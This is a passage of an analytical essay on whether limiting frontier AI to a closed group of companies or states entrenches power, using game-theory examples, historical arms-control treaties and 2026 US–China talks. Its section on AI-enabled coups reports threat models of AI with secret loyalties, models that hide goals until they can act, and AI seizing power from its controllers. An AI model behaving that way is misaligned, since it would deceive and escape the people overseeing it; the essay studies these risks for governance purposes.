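A might still admit B if it cared mostly about the present. Suppose B needs a year to bring C in, so A gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If A values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, the losses are worth 2(δ + δ² + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the first-year gain whenever δ is above 0.5. A patient company therefore refuses to admit B. In Levenstein and Suslow's work on cartels, patience sustains an agreement, but here it also keeps newcomers out.

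An enforceable delay can persuade A to admit B. If δ is 0.9 and a court would stop B from admitting anyone for seven years, A admits B because it gains more in those seven years than it loses afterwards, but a six-year delay would be too short. A could also demand a permanent veto over new members. It would then admit B at once, but C would be permanently excluded.

A fourth company, D, could also make A willing to open the group. Suppose C would use its position to admit D, and B would earn only 2 in a group of four. A patient B would then no longer want C inside, so A could safely admit B. Acemoglu and colleagues' general result is that an arrangement lasts if the people with the power to change it do not prefer any other arrangement that would itself last. This result is hard to apply in advance to real AI companies, because each would have to predict what several others will want years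 later. A cautious member that cannot predict this may refuse to admit anyone.

### Pressure from outside

In the example, refusing B costs A only the income it gives up. But real outsiders can strike, sue, boycott or vote for a stricter law. If such pressure cost A 2.5 billion a year, A would earn only 2.5 billion alone, less than the 3 billion it would earn in the full group. It would then admit B even though it knew C would follow. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites similarly gave more people the vote in the 19th century because they feared a revolution.

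Members of a governing body can protect themselves from replacement by writing a veto into its rules. In *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (2010), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model governments whose members differ in competence and enjoy being in office. If serving members have no veto over their replacement, the most competent government eventually takes power. If they have any veto at all, a less competent government can stay in power forever, possibly even the least competent one.

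The same paper finds that governments with fewer vetoes adapt better when circumstances change and different people become the most competent. This is a particular worry for AI, because board members chosen for their knowledge of 2026 systems might have little idea how to judge the systems of 2031, yet could keep their seats if new appointments needed their consent.

### Why rulers have needed other people

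Outside pressure works because the people in charge depend on other people's cooperation. A president who ignores an election result needs soldiers to obey him and officials to keep working. If enough of them refuse, he has to leave. Company directors depend on their staff in a similar way, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when nearly all the employees threatened to resign.

Governments also need money, and Dean Ball observes in *These Parchment Barriers* that they have raised it from the wages and production of people who had to be willing to pay. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes that the views are his own. He thinks machines may soon do the work of soldiers and police, and that states may be able to draw revenue from data centres instead of people's labour. A government with such machines and revenue would have much less reason to bargain with its citizens.

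In the example, if A no longer needed its engineers, its customers or the voters, their protests would do it little harm, and it could keep refusing newcomers.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a very small group could use AI to take over a state. It considers AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

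They are most concerned about three developments:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A soldier may refuse an illegal order, but an AI system that puts its leader's instructions first would not. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen automatically, because there will probably be pressure for systems that follow the law and ethical norms. It worries more about haste and vague rules. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.
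- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project might have a system built that appears to serve everyone but actually serves him. If the system then helped to develop its successors, it could pass the same loyalty on to them. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though these were demonstrations.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might keep the best systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. Forethought calculates that a leading project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of an AI by 2030, if AI by then is as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would amount to between 5 and 50 billion workers. Whoever could give all of them orders would have more skilled labour than any government has today.

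Restricting frontier development to a closed group gives that group exclusive access by design. It could also make secret loyalties in the group's systems harder to detect, because outsiders would have only weaker AI to examine them with. Forethought therefore considers the danger significantly higher with one frontier project than with several, though it thinks the risk is serious in both cases.

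The new ruler would also be hard to remove. In Svolik's data, insiders brought down most of the dictators who lost power by nonconstitutional means. A ruler who replaced his allies with AI would not have to fear them, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. He could leave AI systems to pursue his goals long into the future.

One reason for doubt is that this ruler would need AI that reliably obeys him, which developers have not yet built. OpenAI could not keep its own agents from attacking Hugging Face in July. Forethought replies that AI which only seemed loyal could still carry out a coup, and might then seize power from the person who ordered it. Everyone else would be no better off if it did.

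The armed forces would also have to give AI control of real weapons, which they may be slow to do. Forethought agrees that they will probably be careful at first, but thinks competition with a rival country could lead them to skip precautions. No past case shows how soldiers, judges and legislators would respond, because no country has been able to replace most of its army with machines.

### Losing control without a coup

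People could also lose control gradually, without anyone breaking the law. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections. Voters choose the candidate who offers them the most generous benefits, and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what information reaches the public.

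How plausible this is depends partly on who owns the AI hardware. Economic power is still fairly dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. AI hardware is much more concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.

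If AI came to do most of the work that people now do, a larger share of income would go to the owners of the hardware it runs on. The companies that own this hardware rent much of their computing power to customers, compete with each other and have to obey the courts, so their present holdings don't mean that they rule anyone. But a law that let only two or three companies build frontier AI would direct still more income to those companies, and they could spend part of it on keeping the law in place.

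A gradual loss of control may be harder to resist than a coup because people have no obvious moment to object. Each renewal of the restriction could look reasonable, particularly if the companies supply the evidence for renewal.

### A rough estimate of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on 26 November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It appeared on the forum LessWrong and in Forethought's newsletter, so it isn't wholly independent of Forethought's earlier work.

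The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought superintelligence this century was 60% likely, and a solution to alignment 70% likely if it came, would put the chance that both assumptions hold and this outcome follows at 0.6 × 0.7 × 23%, or about 10%. That figure excludes cases in which alignment fails, where a small group might still seize power for a while or lose it to the AI.

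Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who allies with a leading AI company. The routes involving company leaders add up to about 8%. A company would have to overcome its own government, which can notice that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Some of the numbers are the author's direct gut estimates, and the rest come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question into parts can expose a bad assumption, but the result is still a guess. The author also gives wide ranges. The 23% is therefore best read as one informed person's view that the danger is substantial.

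The list of routes may be more useful than the total, because different restrictions would affect the routes differently. If the democracies closed their AI industry to newcomers and slowed it down, an autocracy outside the agreement would have a better chance of overtaking them. An agreement that included the autocracy would reduce that risk if each side could check the other's compliance.

Even with inspectors and a legal charter, a single national project would put the two parties that could most easily abuse it, the head of government and the leading company, in the same organisation from the start. A licensing system that kept several companies separate from the government would make such abuse harder.

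The lower figure for company leaders also depends on the government staying strong enough to intervene. If the police, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies all relied on one company's AI, the government might not dare to confront that company. A restriction that left only one supplier could therefore increase the risk from company leaders.

### Could open competition end with one winner?

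Letting as many developers as possible compete may not prevent lock-in. The leading companies have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could correspond to a huge difference in ability once AI does most AI research and progress speeds up.

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its rivals. If AI makes research ten times as fast, that lead grows to 40 months of progress at the present pace. The rivals may speed up in the same way four months later, and would catch up if the leader then reached some limit. But the leader might use those four months to develop weapons or make the government dependent on it. Cotra thinks the government might eventually have no protection against the leading company's AI except that same AI.

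Sam Altman, who heads a leading AI company, has apparently considered this outcome too. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that in one of his three scenarios, a company is powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. This is a second-hand account of a possibility, so it gives little indication of how likely he thinks it is.

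If Cotra is right, having many developers today does not guarantee that power will be spread widely later. Some people conclude that a limited group, with rules agreed in advance, would be safer. The group could slow research enough that no one's lead becomes decisive. If it held the pace to twice today's, a four-month lead would equal eight months of progress at today's pace instead of 40. The group could then admit others gradually.

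Amodei wants governments to form part of such a group. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical newsletter essay, quotes a CBS interview in which he said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He preferred some form of oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, which he expected to take years to arrange. Voters in each country could still replace their own government, and no government could direct the AI alone. On the three tests, the group would be closed to most countries at first, but its members would answer to many people.

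Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises a related argument by the writer Alex Chalmers, who thinks decentralisation works only inside a framework that can coordinate local groups, set limits and intervene when something goes wrong. He therefore favours bounded decentralisation with constitutional safeguards. By this reasoning, a country might need a strong central authority to stop the largest company from absorbing or controlling the others, much as competition authorities try to do now.

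The newsletter objects that Amodei's idea of democracy starts too late. In its view, a legitimate process would first ask people whether to build machines that could replace them, and he has already made that choice for them. This matters for lock-in because a larger membership cannot undo everything the founders did. If the founders had already let AI take over most jobs, members who joined ten years later could vote on how to use AI but might be unable to reverse the change.

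Cotra's own remedies don't involve a closed group. She considers keeping several companies at the same level, but points out that a tighter race would leave them less time for safety and that the balance would be hard to maintain. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so they could not keep the best AI for themselves. The second would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. A third party would have to check compliance with both rules.

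The sales rule conflicts with the need to keep some dangerous abilities secret. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, selling it to anyone who pays would be reckless. A government could let companies remove that ability from the public version, but a company might then remove useful abilities too and give the same reason. The inspectors would need enough expertise to judge such claims.

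The argument about a single winner is a strong reply to the view that competition alone will keep power dispersed, but it supports limits on speed and secret use more than it supports a fixed list of developers. The case for a limited group is stronger when outsiders would otherwise ignore those limits and win, especially if the likely winner is an autocracy. But the group is the safer path to wider control only if it eventually admits others, and its members would face the same temptation as company A. Publishing the conditions for admission and having an independent body apply them would help, because the members would no longer decide each admission themselves.

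### What makes a restriction reversible

A legislature can repeal a restriction without undoing its effects. Suppose a law allows only one company to build frontier AI, with a sunset clause that ends the restriction after five years. Others may then compete again, but they need chips, trained people and reasonably good AI to do so. The company will have five more years of research than they do, most of the experienced engineers, and AI that can help it improve further.

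Whether the members keep building therefore matters. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would also stop its founders, so they would not gain a growing technical lead. The two-member council could still refuse to share power, but it would not have better AI than its critics. Under MAGIC, by contrast, the facility would control the rules and have the only frontier systems.

If a restriction limits control to a group of firms, it is easiest to reverse when a legislature and courts outside the group can change it and the state does not depend on any one of the firms to enforce the change. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for the armed forces and other critical systems from several providers. It also wants AI projects to share their most capable systems with several independent bodies and protect those systems even from the projects' own senior executives. Independent experts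 should be able to examine the models, training data and code for secret loyalties.

Outside developers could also keep some capacity while the restriction lasts. They might train models somewhat below the frontier, or use the insiders' models for their own research. The law could protect their right to hire people who leave the insiders. These measures would weaken the restriction, because the outsiders would be better able to break it. A government would have to decide how much extra risk to accept to avoid depending on the insiders permanently.

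Safeguards against a seizure of power have to be in place before AI can substantially help anyone carry one out. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might try to remove them, but argues that some, such as legislative oversight, cannot be cancelled by one person, and that good safeguards might keep a tempting opportunity from arising. Leaders also have a reason to accept safeguards early, while they don't know who would otherwise end up in control.

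States have no legislature above them that could reopen a closed group. A member can protect itself by keeping the means to leave, including its own chips, data centres and engineers. If it moved all of these to a shared facility in another country, its legal right to withdraw would be of little use. However, a state that can leave easily can also easily start racing to develop frontier AI, so an easily reversed treaty gives the other members less security. Members can reduce this risk by inspecting the capacity each one keeps at home.

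Outsiders also need some protection. If only the founders can amend the treaty, other states may have to wait for their permission even after the danger has passed. Letting a large majority of all participating states change the membership would remove the founders' veto. Powerful founders might refuse to join on those terms, since they would face the same problem as company A.

Whether a restriction can be reversed also depends on who controls AI within each state. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, reports that Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A parliament or court could then examine the executive's plans without relying on the executive's AI. Forethought says that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

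These domestic rules matter to the other members too. If one person took over a member state, he would also take over its seat in the group and the AI systems on its territory. If that state were far ahead in AI, he might dominate the other members. Their governments would have good reason to ask who controls that state's military AI, though few states would let foreigners inspect their chain of command.

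## What happened when states formed closed groups?

States have tried several times to control a dangerous rivalry by giving a few countries a special position. The five cases in the table range from an atomic monopoly that the Soviet Union rejected to an Antarctic group whose voting membership has more than doubled. None closely matches frontier AI, but in each case the founders had to decide who belonged, who could change the rules, and what to offer everyone else.

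| Arrangement | Insiders | How others could get in | How the rules could change | Conflict among insiders | Conflict with outsiders | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | The United States at first, then all members of a new authority | Accept the treaty | Nobody drafted a full treaty | None, since the authority never existed | The Soviet Union and Britain built their own bombs | Never began |
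| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | No route | Agreement of all five | Fell for about a decade, then rose until Japan left | Little while it lasted | Until the end of 1936 |
| Permanent seats on the UN Security Council (1945) | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France, China | Charter amendment | Two thirds of UN members, including all five | Frequent deadlock, but no open war between sitting members | Repeated demands for seats | 81 years so far |
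| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The same five countries | No route for a state that first tested after 1966 | A majority that includes all five and every member of a 35-state board | Rivalry, but joint pressure on other states | Four other states have the bomb | In force since 1970 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Twelve founders | Join, then do substantial research there | Agreement of all voting members | Fell sharply | Protests in the 1980s, which faded as critics joined | In force since 1961 |

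How long a group lasts is a poor measure of success by itself, since a group can last because it works or because nobody can change it.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect all others. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

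The two superpowers could not agree on the order of these steps. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying all existing ones within three months, before working out controls. The United States would then have disarmed before anyone could check for secret Soviet work. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

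Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), argues that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other demanded. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Stalin ordered an all-out atomic programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. If Stalin was already determined to have a bomb, no sequence of steps would have satisfied him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

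The American monopoly also shut out Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended nearly all sharing of atomic secrets. A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested it in 1952. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought the decision was almost instinctive for a country that saw itself as a great power, so Britain might well have built a bomb even if the United States had kept sharing. Building its own weapons got Britain back into close cooperation with the United States, which resumed in 1958 after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

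### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended an expensive naval arms race. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, some of them still under construction. The five countries also agreed not to sell their warships to other countries' navies, or build ships for them above the treaty limits.

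Competition soon moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number. Members began building them right up to that size. A second treaty limited the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets in 1930, but France and Italy refused to accept the same limits. A cap on large AI training runs could similarly lead companies to put the effort they save into better algorithms or more computing power to run finished models.

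Many Japanese officers found the three-to-five ratio humiliating. Sadao Asada describes in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) how these officers forced out the admirals who had supported the treaty. Japan asked for equality, the other members refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. Under the treaty's terms, one member's withdrawal ended the limits for all of them.

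The ratio was arguably generous to Japan, because American industry could build far more than five ships for every three Japanese ones. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not match. A fixed share can therefore cause resentment even when it gives a country more than it could win in an open race.

Scholars also disagree about how much good the treaty did. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argues that the interwar limits restrained the democracies more than Japan. The treaty's defenders can reply that Congress chose not to build all the ships the treaty allowed the United States.

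### The permanent seats

The UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council, and each can veto any decision that is not procedural. Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five, so any one of them can stop other countries from removing the veto.

States without permanent seats on the UN Security Council have forced one change to its membership. By 1963 the UN had more than twice as many members as in 1945, many of them former colonies, and the General Assembly voted to raise the number of elected seats on the Council from six to ten. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members nevertheless ratified the amendment by 1965. Refusing would have offended dozens of new states, and the amendment did not affect their veto power as permanent members. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned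 together for permanent seats since 2004 without success.

A permanent seat on the UN Security Council can change hands without an amendment to the UN Charter. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taiwan, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Even when a country keeps its seat, other countries may have a say in which government represents it.

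No two sitting permanent members of the UN Security Council have openly gone to war with each other, but their seats are probably not the reason. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1986), credits nuclear weapons, the division of power between two blocs and reconnaissance satellites, among other causes. John Mueller replied in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that memories of the Second World War and satisfaction with the postwar order would have been enough to prevent war without nuclear weapons. Neither treats the permanent seats as a main cause.

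### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five countries had done. Other countries that sign promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate on disarmament.

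Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, closing the group of nuclear powers was easier than keeping the promises made to the states outside it. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its parties would decide whether to extend it. That decision gave the states without nuclear weapons a rare chance to demand more disarmament, but in 1995 they agreed to make the treaty permanent. Many have since complained that the nuclear powers are not disarming, and in 2017 more than 120 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

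India refused to sign the NPT because it considered the division between the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and everyone else discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined, gave notice of withdrawal in 2003, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Membership has not always protected states from attack either. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, although Iraq and Iran were both parties to the treaty.

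Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. It is hard to say how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to this, because states that never wanted a bomb were the most likely to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

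Francis Gavin puts more weight on American pressure in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015). The United States offered allies protection and threatened to withdraw it if they built a bomb. South Korea dropped a secret programme under such pressure in the 1970s. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), describe the treaty as collusion between the two superpowers, who were rivals but both benefited from keeping other states out. The collusion they describe is the closest precedent for a joint American and Chinese limit on AI.

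### The Antarctic Treaty

The Antarctic Treaty is the most open of the five. Any UN member may join, and a country that joins can vote for as long as it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity" on the continent, for example by setting up a station. The number of voting members has grown from 12 to 29. The founders keep their votes even if they stop doing research.

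Admission still depends partly on the existing members, who decide by consensus whether an applicant's research is substantial. One objection is therefore enough to delay an application, and in 2024 the members failed to agree on those from Canada and Belarus. The research requirement also favours countries that can afford a polar programme.

Outside pressure probably helped to open the Antarctic Treaty group. In 1983 Malaysia brought Antarctica before the UN General Assembly and argued that a few countries should not govern it for everyone. Brazil and India gained votes in the group that year, and China did in 1985. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. The members had a reason to admit large developing countries, because each admission weakened the charge of exclusion.

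Conflict among the founders also fell. Britain, Argentina and Chile claim overlapping territory in Antarctica, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British one. The Antarctic Treaty froze such claims, banned military bases and let each voting member inspect any station. When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, neither left the treaty. Arguably, the members gave up little, because Antarctica had little military value. The treaty has also never been tested by the discovery of something there that a major power badly wanted.

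### What is different about AI

Governments ordered the battleships and bombs that these treaties limited, but private companies build most frontier AI. A government that signs an AI agreement therefore needs the legal power to make its companies comply. But it may be able to act quickly when it chooses. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign from American users, so it disabled the models for everyone.

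AI also changes faster than treaties do. A battleship took about three years to build, so Japan's two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty gave its rivals time to respond. In AI, two years is several times as long as the leaders' current advantage over open models. The treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical change, but an AI agreement's technical limits would need revising far more often. Scher and colleagues give this need as one reason for a small council, though a technical body could also make the revisions.

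Inspectors can measure uranium, and distant instruments can detect a nuclear test. The naval treaty, by contrast, relied mostly on what members declared. The British discovered that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the tonnage limit only when it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. Cheating on an AI agreement would be even harder to catch, since a copied model has no weight to measure and an improved training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. Chips and large data centres are the easiest parts to find. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* reports that members of Congress want exported chips to be able to reveal their location. Such tracking could help verify an agreement, but it would cover less of China's computing power as China builds more of its own chips.

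Defecting from an AI agreement could also bring a much larger reward. A few extra battleships would have made Japan somewhat stronger, and an illegal mine in Antarctica would make its owner somewhat richer, but a state that secretly kept training AI might gain a permanent lead. The five cases are therefore a better guide to how to treat outsiders than to whether insiders would keep an AI agreement.

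### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun talks, but these have produced little so far. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue on AI, held as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue.

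During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November", while Beijing called them an AI dialogue and wrote "in November".

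Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

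VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. They also haven't defined what counts as a major military action. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the agreement's wording without exercising much judgement.

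The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. But in early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and He apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

The incident channel would need rules that do not yet exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an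 accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably count under Triolo's standard but might not under Chan's, since it did little economic harm.

Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that September's results may be close to the most the US and China can achieve together. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it second. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that "development is paramount". Trump says he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

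The dialogue gives the two governments none of the three powers, so it is not yet a closed group. Because it takes place within trade talks, a dispute over chips could interrupt it. China has been restrained so far. After the United States tightened its chip rules in November, China still extended its suspension of export curbs on minerals such as gallium, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times.

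### The countries without a seat

When Anthropic disabled its models in June, companies and governments in allied countries lost access to them without warning or any right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best AI is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. They think this matters most for cyber defence, although most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords.

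Export controls on hardware also affect countries other than their main target. The American rule of 16 November was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence when an American competitor there does not. The rule could matter a great deal to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027.

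Middle powers have asked for more influence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they must act together, because countries excluded from decisions end up being harmed by them. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among all its members in August 2025, but neither can make binding rules. Xi also wants the UN to take a leading role. That would give other countries a say, and it would suit China, which has many supporters in the General Assembly and would not have to accept American leadership.

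Most of these countries can't afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. They suggest that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve, and pool resources with their neighbours.

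Pooling can make protection against exclusion affordable. Suppose a country estimates a 10% chance each year of losing access to foreign AI, which would cost it $30 billion. Full protection is worth up to $3 billion a year to that country. A frontier programme at $20 billion a year is far too expensive for it alone, but ten such countries could share one for $2 billion each. These figures are invented, and a joint programme might be slow or fail, but the calculation suggests that a large increase in the risk of exclusion is more likely to produce a few regional projects than dozens of national ones.

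Open-weight models are cheaper but less capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare raw ability. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would have useful tools but would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model.

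### Would a two-state group calm the race?

An agreement between the United States and China would directly restrain the two countries most able to race to develop frontier AI. It could also reassure other governments, if they believed that neither power was about to dominate them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) suggests that two superpowers can persuade many states not to build a weapon when they offer protection and benefits and penalize defiance.

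The two-country council that Scher and colleagues propose would have a harder task in one respect, because the two countries would depend on outsiders for the hardware they wanted to control. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes much of the memory. These suppliers could help enforce an agreement, but they could also demand a say in it.

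Scher and colleagues warn that other countries would eventually catch up if the United States and China limited only themselves. If all the other countries pooled the 10% of computing power that the pair does not control, they would start with a ninth of the pair's total. If the pair froze its total while theirs grew by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, they would catch up in about 1.8 to 3.2 years. In practice they would not pool everything, and they might not get enough chips, but better algorithms would reduce the computing power they needed. An agreement between two states could therefore plausibly cover a short slowdown, but a halt of several decades would need the consent of many others or constant coercion.

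If the pair agreed to limit dangerous models, the agreement would probably also stop Chinese companies from publishing new open-weight models, which outsiders can now fall back on. Other countries would then have ageing models, no guaranteed access to better ones, and a stronger reason to build their own. China was once in this position itself. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to give it a promised sample atomic bomb. China built its own, code-named the project 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested the bomb in 1964.

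Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it governs the world in practice. Countries outside the project might steal its models, cut safety work to catch up, or attack it. To make this less likely, the paper suggests giving outsiders large benefits and credibly promising not to violate their sovereignty. It also suggests that the project's members agree in advance to renegotiate its governance after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

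Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, which would exclude China. That might reduce the risk of autocracy, but it would put the strongest rival in the position that makes an outsider dangerous. A group of just the United States and China would solve that problem but leave out about 80% of the world's people. Most of their governments could not build a frontier model soon, but a promise of lasting access would mean little to them if either founder could revoke it as quickly as the United States did in June.

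## Which rules limit entrenchment, and what do they cost?

Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise if the founders alone decide whether to keep it. Rules against entrenchment let other people make some of the founders' decisions, such as who joins the group, when its powers end and who can overrule it. The founders may then try to influence those people. The rules can also slow decisions, spread secrets and let in new competitors, which may weaken the restriction.

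### A charter with nine seats

Suppose a country requires a nine-member board to approve every frontier model before its release. The board decides by majority vote, and the current developers choose its first members. Three members leave each year, and an outside body appoints their successors. The board's powers expire after three years unless the legislature renews them.

| Time | Founding members | Outside appointees | Can the founding members win a vote alone? |
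|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| After one year | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| After two years | 3 | 6 | No |
| After three years | 0 | 9 | No, and the powers lapse without renewal |

Five votes make a majority, so the founding bloc loses control after two years, but some of its decisions can last longer. Nobody can recall a model once the board has let a company publish its weights, and the founders' rules stay in force until someone changes them. If a change needs seven votes, the three founding members who remain in the third year can block it. A charter should therefore let a simple majority change the founders' rules.

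Staggered terms keep experience on the board, since six members stay each time three leave. The governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, with one of the seven seats falling vacant every two years, which makes it hard for a president to replace them all quickly. But a board that starts with nine founding members should not copy that timetable, because replacing one member every two years would let the founders keep their majority for ten years.

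### How the founders could keep control of the board

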